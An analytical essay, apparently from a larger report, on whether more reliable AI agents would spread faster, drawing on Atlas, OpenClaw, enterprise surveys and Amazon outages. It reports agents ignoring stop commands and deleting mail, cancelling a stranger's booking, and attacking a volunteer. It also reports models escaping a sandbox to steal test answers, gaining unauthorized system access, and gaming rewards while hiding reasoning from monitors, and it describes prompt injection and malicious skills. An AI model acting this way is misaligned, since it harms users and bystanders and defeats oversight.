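Atlas's known security flaw and short life are weak evidence that customers rejected it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes the closure as a consolidation of products. In March, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas in one desktop app. The release notes list no Atlas updates after that month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told employees that "fragmentation has been slowing us down", according to Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*. OpenAI also closed Sora, a video app that had no agent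 for attackers to hijack.

Low use could still have contributed, since a company has less reason to merge a product that is doing well on its own. OpenAI published no usage figures for Atlas, so outsiders can't tell whether few people used it. If so, poor performance is as plausible a cause as security concerns. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that the agent tended to stop after a few minutes, which made it less useful for long tasks. OpenAI promised that the replacement, ChatGPT Work, could work on a project for hours.

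The replacement can also do more with a user's accounts and files than Atlas could at launch. Its desktop browser supports downloads, which OpenAI had initially ruled out for the Atlas agent. Users can also install an extension that lets ChatGPT work in their regular Chrome browser, using accounts they are already signed in to, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. OpenAI probably would not have given the agent this additional access if it had closed Atlas because of prompt injection.

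Its competitors also kept offering browser agents. Anthropic offers its Chrome extension to customers, though its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* calls prompt injection "a moving target". Administrators on Enterprise plans can limit the extension to approved websites. In September, researchers showed that a malicious browser extension could take over the AI features of Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026). Google and Microsoft had already fixed the flaw in their browsers when 窓の杜's *たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?* (2026) reported it.

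Browser agents clearly remained on sale, but it is much less clear that people adopted them as widely as coding agents. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) found that the number of people using desktop AI apps from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft at the company's customers grew by 43 percent between January and June, but it gives no figure for browser agents.

OpenAI widened the access of ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on the company's servers, in stages. In July 2026 the browser couldn't sign in to websites or make payments, and a task stopped if it needed either, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. By August it could sign in and stay signed in. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the safeguards that came with the change. The session is separate from the user's own browser, a second model checks each sign-in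 request for signs of phishing, and the user enters the password in a form that the agent can't see.

OpenAI thus gave the agent more access and better protection at the same time, as the acceleration argument would predict, though it may have planned to add sign-in soon regardless of the safeguards. The new safeguards mainly protect the password and the user's other accounts. They do less once the agent is inside an account, where it can still read a message with hidden instructions. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* (2026) makes this point and quotes OpenAI's warning that its safeguards "do not eliminate every risk".

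## OpenClaw, a personal agent that spread despite warnings

OpenAI warned customers about the flaw in Atlas but kept supporting and repairing the browser. OpenClaw had no company behind it when people began installing it in large numbers. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025 and gave it away. He warned that "most non-techies should not install this", as Cruz quotes in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. In its first weeks, OpenClaw was therefore close to what the reply describes, an agent that spread although nobody vouched for it.

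### What OpenClaw can do on a user's computer

OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can read, copy and change its code. It runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, so they can assign it tasks from a phone. The user connects it to a language model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and to email, calendars and other accounts.

In *ASTELD*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) describe the March 2026 version of OpenClaw. The agent had all the rights of the user's account on the computer, and it stored access keys unencrypted. It reloaded its long-term memory from text files at every start, so an attacker who changed those files could influence it long afterwards. It asked for approval before some commands, but users could choose to always allow a type of action, and most did, according to a Microsoft assessment that Li and colleagues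 cite.

Users can extend the agent with add-ons called skills. A skill is mainly a page of instructions for doing a particular job. People share skills through a public registry, ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there.

### Growth and warnings side by side

The usual measure of OpenClaw's growth is its number of stars on GitHub, where users click a star to bookmark or endorse a project. This table combines star counts and events from Li and colleagues, Cruz, Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026), Goldman's *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026), CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*:

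| 2026 | Growth | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 to February 8 | More than 30,000 installations visible on the internet | A security company finds 341 malicious skills among 2,857 |
| February 12 to 15 | 196,000 stars | A security researcher suggests that average users stay away |
| March 3 to 10 | 250,829 stars; nearly 1,000 people queue to have it installed | Chinese government agencies issue two alerts |
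| March 24 | 335,000 stars | |
| Late April | More than 360,000 stars | More than 100 security advisories on record |
| August 26 | About 388,000 stars | |

The 30,000 installations are evidence of carelessness as well as growth. By default, OpenClaw accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. Users who wanted to reach its control page from elsewhere often put another program in front of it, which made internet visitors look local, or switched on a setting whose name included the words "allow insecure". OpenClaw still required a password, but it let users choose the single letter "a". Cruz's employer, the security company Bitsight, arrived at the 30,000 by scanning the internet daily for 13 days and counting every separate installation it saw. The installations were not all online at once, and being visible does not necessarily mean that an installation was broken into.

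The malicious skills did more direct harm. According to Li and colleagues, the main campaign showed users a fake error message and told them to paste in a command, which installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Later counts put the number of malicious skills at 1,184.

Large companies began promoting OpenClaw in March. On March 6, engineers from Tencent's cloud business installed it for students, retirees, office workers and others who lined up outside the company's Shenzhen headquarters (Fortune, 2026). Alibaba and Baidu offered one-click installation. Shenzhen's Longgang district announced subsidies of up to 2 million yuan, about $290,000, for projects based on OpenClaw, while the national alerts of March 8 and 10 warned of prompt injection and stolen data. Later that month, OpenClaw "took center stage" at Nvidia's annual conference, according to *OpenClaw’s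 ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (Vanian, 2026).

The people who installed OpenClaw without a company's help were mostly enthusiasts who could manage a difficult setup and were curious about the result. Many ordinary users came once Tencent, a well-known company, would install it for them. The project had fixed more than 40 vulnerabilities in February, but few people in the queue are likely to have known that. They may have trusted OpenClaw because Tencent seemed to, or they may have already wanted it and needed someone to set it up.

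### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director at Meta, described losing control of an OpenClaw agent that was sorting email. Willison reproduces Yue's account and describes a screenshot of the chat.

1. Yue tried the agent on a small test inbox, with instructions to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. This worked well.
2. Yue gave it the same task on a real inbox, which was much larger.
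3. The mail took up so much of the model's input that OpenClaw compressed the earlier conversation to make room. The instruction to wait for approval was lost.
4. The agent started moving mail to the trash. Its target was everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of messages to keep.
5. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes Yue told it to stop three times, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". It continued to run commands.
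6. Yue couldn't stop it from the phone and ran to the computer to shut it down.

Gmail normally keeps deleted email in the trash for 30 days, so the mail may have been recoverable. It is unclear why the instructions to the agent had no effect. The model may have failed to follow them, or they may have reached it only after the current batch of commands had finished.

The test inbox had given Yue good reason to trust the agent with small inboxes. But the agent had never had to compress its instructions there, so even a thousand successful trials would not have shown what it would do when it had to. People usually choose trials where little is at stake, and these also tend to be short and simple, so they leave out the length and clutter that cause trouble in real work. Some of the coding agents in Zhong and colleagues' reports had also lost instructions through compression.

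That mistake harmed Yue, who was using the agent, but agents can also harm people who never chose to use them. In August, an OpenClaw agent that was trying to get its user a place at an Australian gym found that the booking site let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation. It cancelled the place of the first person on the waiting list and reported that its user had moved up from fourth to third. In February, a volunteer rejected an agent's proposed change to a programming library, and the agent published an article attacking the volunteer, although some people doubt that it acted without its owner's direction. The gym agent's owner got what he or she wanted and might not consider this a failure. This fits the acceleration argument's premise that people who deploy agents bear only part of the harm.

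### What the add-on registry contained

Few people seem to have examined the skills that users were adding to their agents. For *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) copied ClawHub's full listings on June 22 and July 14 and reconstructed those of March 20 from archived records and creation dates. The number of skills grew by about 350 a day from March to June, from 33,399 to 65,175, and by about 130 a day between the June and July copies.

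In June, 78 percent of skills had no stars or comments. Of the skills that Xiong and Zhang could analyze, 85 percent showed signs of at least one sensitive ability, most often running commands (58 percent) or using the network (57 percent). Their detector mostly searched for patterns in the text, and a web address alone could count as network use. The 85 percent is therefore an estimate of how many skills called for some caution, and most of those skills were probably harmless.

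ClawHub also had results from three automated scanners, which disagreed on 38 percent of the skills that all three had checked (23,702 of 61,990). Two reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught 61 percent of the skills that the reviewers thought a person should look at more closely, and the worst caught 22 percent. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, an estimated 24 percent needed a closer look. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose archived files still matched the current version, and that pool may differ from the rest of the registry.

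Cautious users could not reliably tell safe skills from dangerous ones, so safer skills alone would have attracted few additional people to OpenClaw. Better scanners could have affected adoption more, because users would have seen the scan results.

### What users reported

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, examined what users said about security. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, dated January to July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might describe a security problem, and human reviewers kept 162. The researchers also kept 180 of 358 GitHub reports that OpenClaw's developers had labeled as security issues.

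They identified 521 weaknesses in these 342 reports. Problems with access, such as exposed control pages and agents with more rights than they needed, made up 35 percent. Another 18 percent involved leaks of sensitive data, and 17 percent involved prompt injection or other harmful input. One user wrote that the agent had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another user's agent got stuck repeating a task overnight and used about 2 million tokens, the units of text that model developers charge for.

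The researchers treat these as reports of concerns and did not confirm that an attacker could exploit each one. They may also have missed many. They found no errors in the 500 rejected posts they checked, but the models' true error rate on rejected posts could still be as high as 0.6 percent (3/500). Across some 24,000 rejected posts, that would mean about 140 missed reports, nearly as many as the researchers found.

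Even with those added, only about 1 percent of posts described a concrete security problem. People who read the warnings and stayed away have little reason to post in a forum for OpenClaw users, so we can't tell from the forums how many people the warnings deterred, and the low share doesn't necessarily mean that users didn't care about security.

In the replies to the posts, Akhond and colleagues found 543 suggestions for making the agent safer. The most common was to limit what it could access (27 percent), followed by isolating it from the rest of the computer (17 percent). One user advised giving the agent its own GitHub token that could only propose changes. Willison ran OpenClaw inside a container, which separates a program from the user's other files, and many people bought a separate small computer for it. These users adopted an unreliable agent without accepting all of its risks.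 They were already using OpenClaw, but if it had been more trustworthy, they might also have given it access to their main email accounts.

### Whether people kept using it

Star counts don't show how many people still use OpenClaw, because people rarely remove a star when they stop using a program. Estimates of active users are no more reliable. Li and colleagues give more than 3 million a month as of April, while Fang (2026), in *China’s OpenClaw craze*, gives 20 million. Li and colleagues also report about 500,000 running installations and about the same number visible on the internet. Both figures can be right only if almost nobody ran OpenClaw privately, so the figure for running installations probably comes from scans that miss private ones.

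Token use is better evidence of activity, since an agent consumes tokens only when it runs. One Chinese AI company said its token consumption rose sixfold as customers ran OpenClaw, according to CGTN. Chinese models also overtook American ones during the boom on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. However, OpenRouter's data cover only a fraction of the world's use, according to Taipei Times (2026). Agents stuck in a loop also use tokens, so part of the increase is waste.

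OpenClaw's boom was over by late summer. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) reports that the project averaged 5,900 new stars a day in February and March, but only about 800 a week in the second half of August. Visits halved from a peak of 28.8 million to 14.2 million in April, then fell below 10 million. Weekly downloads peaked at over 1.5 million in mid-March, then fell back to their pre-boom level.

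The fall in downloads exaggerates the loss of users. OpenClaw's developers had released 106 stable versions in 230 days, and existing users downloaded the program again whenever they updated. The developers then released none for nearly seven weeks while they rebuilt it, so downloads would have dropped even if every user had stayed. The pause in releases is a weaker explanation for the decline in visits.

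Downloads peaked soon after the Chinese alerts, and the alerts may have discouraged some people. But the download figures are worldwide, and crazes also end without government warnings. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) attributes the decline there mainly to the difficult setup and the cost of tokens. Costs rose for many users on April 4, when Anthropic stopped letting its Claude subscriptions cover use through OpenClaw. Huxiu also mentions crashes and lost memory. In February, Chinese programmers were earning money by visiting people's homes to install OpenClaw, and by April some offered to remove it.

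Many users seem to have left for other agents. Hermes Agent, an open-source rival released in late February, was gaining nearly 9,000 stars a week in August, more than ten times as many as OpenClaw. It installs with one command, isolates the agent and asks for approval before running dangerous commands. If people switched for these protections, that somewhat supports the acceleration argument, but easy installation may have mattered more. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, said in August that he had stopped using OpenClaw.

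### Restrictions and safer versions

Companies seem to have held back from using OpenClaw on their own, since the Chinese alerts were warnings and Anthropic's restriction concerned payment. Li and colleagues found that OpenClaw had no customers among the 500 largest American companies in April, while about 400 companies used LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents with less than a tenth as many stars. They attributed this to OpenClaw's lack of access controls, activity logs and support contracts. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because LangGraph is a tool for professional developers and OpenClaw is a free program for individuals. Employees may also have installed OpenClaw without asking. Cruz found installations on networks belonging to healthcare, finance and government organizations, and LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI* warns security chiefs that staff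 may adopt it without their approval.

Other developers saw demand for something safer. More than 50 variants appeared within three months, and Li and colleagues found that most changed OpenClaw's security, how it carries out tasks, or where it runs. Tencent's ClawPro added controls for businesses. NanoClaw, which runs everything in containers by default, had about 28,000 stars by late April. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, wrote in February that he was "a bit sus'd to run OpenClaw specifically" but found NanoClaw interesting, partly because its core was short enough to read and check. He had already bought a computer to experiment with such agents but hadn't yet decided which to use.

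Sales figures for ClawPro or Nvidia's version, NemoClaw, would be stronger evidence if they separated companies new to such agents from those that had switched, which total user numbers don't do. If NanoClaw's users would otherwise have run OpenClaw, NanoClaw reduced the risk without speeding adoption.

Safety restrictions can also put users off. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that people complained when the project tightened limits on which files the agent could reach. Such limits prevent some useful work as well as accidents, so their effect on adoption depends on whether users notice the lost work more than the avoided accidents.

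OpenClaw 2.0, released on August 31, tried to improve safety and convenience. It keeps passwords out of the text the model reads and blocks settings that would expose the agent to the internet without a login. It is also much easier to install. The project published the results of 272,000 test attacks, which succeeded 0.5 percent of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user, so the share that caused harm may have been higher. Huxiu ran a headline saying the release could hardly stop the loss of users, but the article appeared only a day after the release, too soon to tell. If users return, easier installation will be as likely a reason as better security.

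## Where unreliability held agents back

OpenClaw's first users could give an agent full access to their computers because they bore most of the risk themselves. Companies that deployed agents in 2025 usually gave them narrower jobs and had people check the results. This is the best evidence against the reply, since these companies did use agents but gave them less to do because the agents were unreliable.

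Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025, all at organizations with at least 250 full-time employees. Of the respondents, 75 percent were testing, deploying or already using some kind of AI agent, but only 15 percent were considering, testing or deploying fully autonomous ones.

### How companies limited their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what companies let agents do. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey of people who build agents. The survey drew 306 responses, but the main results cover only the 86 people whose agents were in production or in trials with real users. Every question was optional, so each figure is based on even fewer answers.

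Of 60 people who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68 percent said ten at most, and 47 percent said fewer than five. A typical attempt in the programming tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues was more than three times as long as the ten-step limit, though the two studies may count steps differently. A short limit makes mistakes much less likely. An agent with a 99 percent chance of getting each step right would fail most 100-step tasks, but it would complete ten steps without a mistake 90 percent of the time. The person who intervenes can also correct a mistake before the agent builds on it.

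Of the 31 respondents, who could choose several methods, 74 percent said their teams use people to evaluate the agent's work. According to the paper, these teams depend mainly on human evaluation, but some may rely more on another method. About half also had a language model judge the output.

Pan and colleagues call reliability the top development problem. In the survey, 11 of 29 respondents (38 percent) ranked "core technical performance" as their biggest challenge, making it the most common choice. That category also includes speed and the capacity to serve more users, so the survey alone is weak evidence for the claim. The interviews are more convincing. Several teams said that errors grew with the complexity of the task, and several had to build tests from scratch because none existed for their kind of work.

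According to Pan and colleagues, teams were able to put unreliable agents into production by using them where mistakes could do little harm. Six of the 20 interviewed teams let the agent read but not change anything. One such agent investigates software faults and reports on them, and engineers decide what to do. Three teams used sandboxes or simulations. One of their agents converts old code in a copy of the system, and the changes go live only after automated checks. Another team built a restricted interface of simplified commands between the agent and the production system. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

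Teams also chose their users with reliability in mind. Employees were the main users of 52 percent of the surveyed agents, and interviewees said they started inside the company because errors there did less harm and someone was available to catch them. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the agent's steps in advance. For example, an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step but can't change the plan.

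These limits also prevent useful work. A read-only agent could not have deleted PocketOS's database, but it could not have fixed the login problem either. A more reliable agent would give such teams less reason to limit it to ten steps or read-only access, as the acceleration argument assumes.

Some of the limits might remain even if agents improve. Interviewees also attributed the short runs to the complexity of their problems and the need for quick responses. Pan and colleagues think human review could remain by design, partly because reviewers have knowledge of the work that the agent lacks. A newer model doesn't always help, and some teams kept old models because an upgrade could break a process they had tuned to the previous one. The limited agents were still useful. Of the respondents who had compared their agent with other software or with human work, 83 percent preferred the agent.

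The sample was far from random, since the researchers began with their own professional contacts and advertised the survey at events for people who build agents. They also studied only agents that reached at least a pilot, so any project that unreliability stopped earlier would be missing from the results. The study may therefore understate how much unreliability holds agents back.

Tests from the end of the same period suggest the caution was reasonable. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer service tasks at a simulated seller of computer parts. The best model in December 2025, GPT-5.2, failed about 40 percent of them. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards and mentioned that the name on the account should be Sarah Kim. GPT-5 took this as an instruction to change the name. A person approving each change would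 probably have noticed the mistake. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the ten-step limits reflect real gaps in what models can do, in which case companies should relax them as models improve.

### What human review costs

Review makes an unreliable agent usable, but a company has to pay the reviewers. In September 2026, researchers at the AI data company Scale AI proposed a way to calculate how much review an agent needs, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), and tried it on audits of hospital records (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *READY or Not*). The agent receives a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or say that the record is insufficient or medically ambiguous, and it states how confident it is.

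The company sets a confidence threshold. It accepts answers at or above the threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. If *c* is the share of answers it accepts, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then the reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

The average cost of a case is the cost of running the agent plus (1 − *c*) times the cost of a review. READY searches for the threshold that reaches a target reliability with the least review. Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half of their 750 cases, aiming 5 percentage points above the target to allow for chance, and then tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval was above the target. No clinicians took part in this experiment, and the researchers assumed that reviewers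 get 90 percent of cases right.

This table gives the results for six of the 16 models they tested, with a target of 76 percent:

| Model | Right without review | Cases needing review | Estimated reliability with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 86.0% |
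| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review. The difference comes from how well each model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, Sonnet 5 had given the right answer higher confidence 68 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 60 percent, counting ties as half. By the formula, about 84 percent of the Sonnet 5 answers that skipped review were right, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4. If the company had picked cases for review at random, it would have needed to review nearly half of either model's work to reach 81 percent, the target plus the margin.

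Suppose a review takes a clinician 15 minutes and a hospital has 98 hours of clinicians' time a month for reviews. With GPT-5.4, the hospital can audit 1,000 cases a month, because 392 of them need review. With Sonnet 5, it can audit about 1,320 in the same hours, because a smaller share need review. If the hospital has more cases to audit and clinicians' time was the limit, this gain in one part of reliability lets it use the agent for about a third more cases, with no gain in average accuracy. A survey that counts organizations using agents would not show the increase.

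The comparison at one target is rough. A threshold can only fall between two confidence levels that a model outputs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro output only five, so no useful threshold was available and every case went to review. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 also ended up well above the required 76 percent. GLM-5.2, which is not in the table, reached an estimated 76.2 percent with only 10.9 percent of cases sent to review, but the estimate was too close to the target to pass the statistical test.

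Higher standards require much more review. At a target of 85 percent, every model needed review on more than 90 percent of cases. This follows largely from the assumptions, because 85 percent plus the margin equals the 90 percent that the reviewers achieve. Still, a slightly higher standard may reduce an agent's share of the work from most of it to almost none.

Real reviewers may get fewer than 90 percent of cases right. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, although a clinician examining an unusual case has a different job from a programmer clicking through prompts. GPT-5.4 would still qualify if reviewers got 80.5 percent of cases right, and Sonnet 5 if they got 67.7 percent right. An agent that can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong therefore needs fewer reviewers, and they can be less accurate.

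### Restrictions after failures at Amazon

Some restrictions reportedly came only after something had gone wrong. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document Amazon prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was deleted from the second.

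The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon called the reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

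There is better evidence that Amazon tightened its controls more broadly. According to Roytburg, CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. Business Insider, citing internal documents, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before it went live, according to NDTV. The rule seems to have applied to all changes to these systems, whether or not AI had helped.

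Amazon had also disputed a report about a December 2025 disruption in its cloud business that involved Kiro, its coding agent. According to GeekWire, Amazon blamed a person who had set up access permissions incorrectly and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. Even if Amazon's explanation is right, the remedy is to limit what an agent can access.

If the reports are right, Amazon slowed changes to a few hundred systems for three months. It did not tell its engineers to stop using AI, and it planned about $200 billion in capital spending for the year, much of it on AI infrastructure. The outages therefore affected Amazon's trust in AI-assisted work on critical systems far more than its decision to use AI.

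### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Only the last reason is directly about trust, though an agent that needs a lot of review also costs more and delivers less. Gartner's analyst Anushree Verma said that most projects at the time were early experiments "mostly driven by hype". A company that ends such an experiment may have had no use for an agent.

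The forecast's deadline is still a year away, so nobody can say whether it was right. A Gartner analyst in Japan repeated it in August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). In November, *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reported that more than half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. That figure doesn't confirm the forecast, because it covers all kinds of AI, and a firm that dropped one project out of twenty counts the same as one that dropped them all.

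Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (May 2026) predicts that by 2027, 40 percent of enterprises will reduce their autonomous agents' independence or shut the agents down because of oversight weaknesses discovered only after incidents in production. If that happens, it will support the reply's claim that companies deploy agents before they are reliable. It will also show that failures later reduce deployment, which adoption figures from the first months can't capture. But Gartner sells advice on managing such risks, and so far there is no count of agents whose independence companies have reduced.

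### Models that developers have not released

Unreliability may hold back the most capable agents most. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described models far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

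The article's sources are anonymous and it gives no figure for "many", so it doesn't establish how common this view is. The employees' worries also differ from most of the failures in the news. They worry that models cheat to earn rewards in training and hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them. Better backups or a confirmation step would not fix these problems, because they are signs that the models have the wrong aims.

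OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic is the only source for that delay. Several employees doubted that such restraint would last and feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

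Models withheld from the public can still be used inside the companies that build them. One proposal the companies are discussing is to reserve the strongest models for their own staff. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

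On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the answers to a test. Nine days later, as TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recounts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' production systems. One of these incidents had gone unnoticed for months. None of the affected organizations had chosen to deploy the models that broke in.

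If the companies hold a model back because they can't control it, then research that solves the problem would bring its release forward, which is the first step of the acceleration argument. The obstacle to release is unusually clear in this case. But a company that uses its best model internally gives up only some of the money that wider deployment would bring, and it keeps a better tool for building the next system. Withholding a model may therefore greatly slow its spread among customers but have much less effect on the race toward more autonomous systems.

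### Whether the limits will last

A defender of the reply can accept that companies limit their agents but argue that the limits affect only how deeply agents are deployed, and that competition will gradually remove them whether or not agents improve. On this view, companies would let agents run longer and change more things anyway because their rivals do, so research on reliability changes at most the order of events.

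Newer surveys don't measure how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes, so they can't show directly whether the limits of 2025 still hold. They do show that deep deployment was still uncommon in 2026. 虎嗅网's *2027年AI趋势转向结果* (2026) reports that only 17 percent of organizations in Gartner's 2026 survey of technology chiefs had deployed agents. The 75 percent figure for 2025 included trials and came from a different group of managers, so the lower figure doesn't mean that use fell. Gartner also found that 22 percent of organizations had spread AI of any kind across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach.

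Programmers have loosened their limits on agents more than most, as the spread of auto mode shows. Even so, Anthropic at first let Enterprise customers choose whether to use it, and most developers in Stack Overflow's April survey still supervised their agents. Coding is also unusual. Pan and colleagues point out that programs and tests can check code within minutes, while an agent that handles insurance claims may get no feedback until a claim fails. Rapid loosening in software is therefore weak evidence about what hospitals and banks will do.

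Some companies may have become more cautious. VentureBeat's surveys recorded a drop in trust between July and August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in became public, which suggests that respondents were reacting to the news.

Employees can get around a company's restrictions on agents. Gartner (2026) said in April that many organizations were blocking or restricting agents and that this was "not a long-term solution", though it had told companies to block AI browsers only a few months before. Employees who can't do their work with approved tools will probably use others in secret, which Gartner considers much riskier. Limits can also remain official policy after people have stopped applying them. *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall* (Blake, 2026) reports that in November the software consultancy Thoughtworks warned of "human in the loop theater", in which approval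 becomes a formality. Such an organization would still say in a survey that people review its agents' work.

Competition gives companies a motive to loosen their limits on agents. In Gartner's risk survey for the third quarter of 2026, losing out to competitors that use AI entered the top five emerging risks (Gartner, 2026). So did getting one's own AI strategy wrong, which is a reason for caution. A Deloitte survey cited by 虎嗅网 found that 74 percent of organizations expected to make at least moderate use of agents by 2027, while only 21 percent had mature rules for governing them. Both surveys record fears and plans, and neither shows that a company removed a safeguard because of a rival.

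The clearest record of human review loosening under pressure comes from the unnamed company that He and colleagues studied. After an internal order to double output, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes and AI reviewed a larger share. The models also improved over the same months, so the engineers may have reviewed less because they were in a hurry, because the agents made fewer mistakes, or both.

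## What the adoption of flawed agents shows about the effect of better ones

The reply concludes that making agents trustworthy would add little to their deployment, because people deploy flawed agents anyway. But a count of flawed agents in use shows only how much people deploy agents at today's reliability. The count could be the same whether better reliability would increase deployment a lot or hardly at all.

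### A simple model of deployment

Suppose that a company hands a task to an agent when the benefit, *b*, is greater than the expected loss, which is the probability of failure, *p*, times the loss if the agent fails, *L*:

*b* > *p* × *L*.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) uses a fuller version of this rule that also subtracts the cost of oversight and interruptions. In its model, long-run deployment is the share of tasks for which the result is positive, so the effect of better reliability depends on how many tasks fall just short of being worthwhile.

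Two invented companies show how much this matters. A retailer and a hospital each have 100 tasks, and handing any of them to an agent brings a benefit of $10. At the retailer, a failure would cost $100 on 50 of the tasks, $1,000 on 30 and $10,000 on 20. At the hospital, a failure would cost $100 on 50 tasks and $1,000,000 on the other 50. The rule gives these numbers of tasks handed to agents:

| Failure rate | Retailer | Hospital |
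|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 80 | 50 |
| 0.05% | 100 | 50 |

At a failure rate of 5 percent, an observer who counted tasks could not tell the retailer from the hospital. Cutting the rate to a hundredth of that doubles deployment at the retailer but adds nothing at the hospital, where the remaining tasks would not be worth handing over until the rate fell below 1 in 100,000. People who give the reply in effect assume that most companies are like the hospital, while those who worry about acceleration assume that most are like the retailer. The wide use of flawed agents fits both assumptions equally well.

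The effect of one improvement can also be a poor guide to the effect of the next. If the failure rate of the retailer's agent fell from 5 to 2 percent, the retailer would still hand over only 50 tasks, because the $1,000 tasks become worthwhile only below 1 percent. An observer might conclude that reliability doesn't matter to the retailer and wrongly expect no change if the rate then fell below 1 percent. Across thousands of companies with different tasks, deployment would probably rise more smoothly as agents improved.

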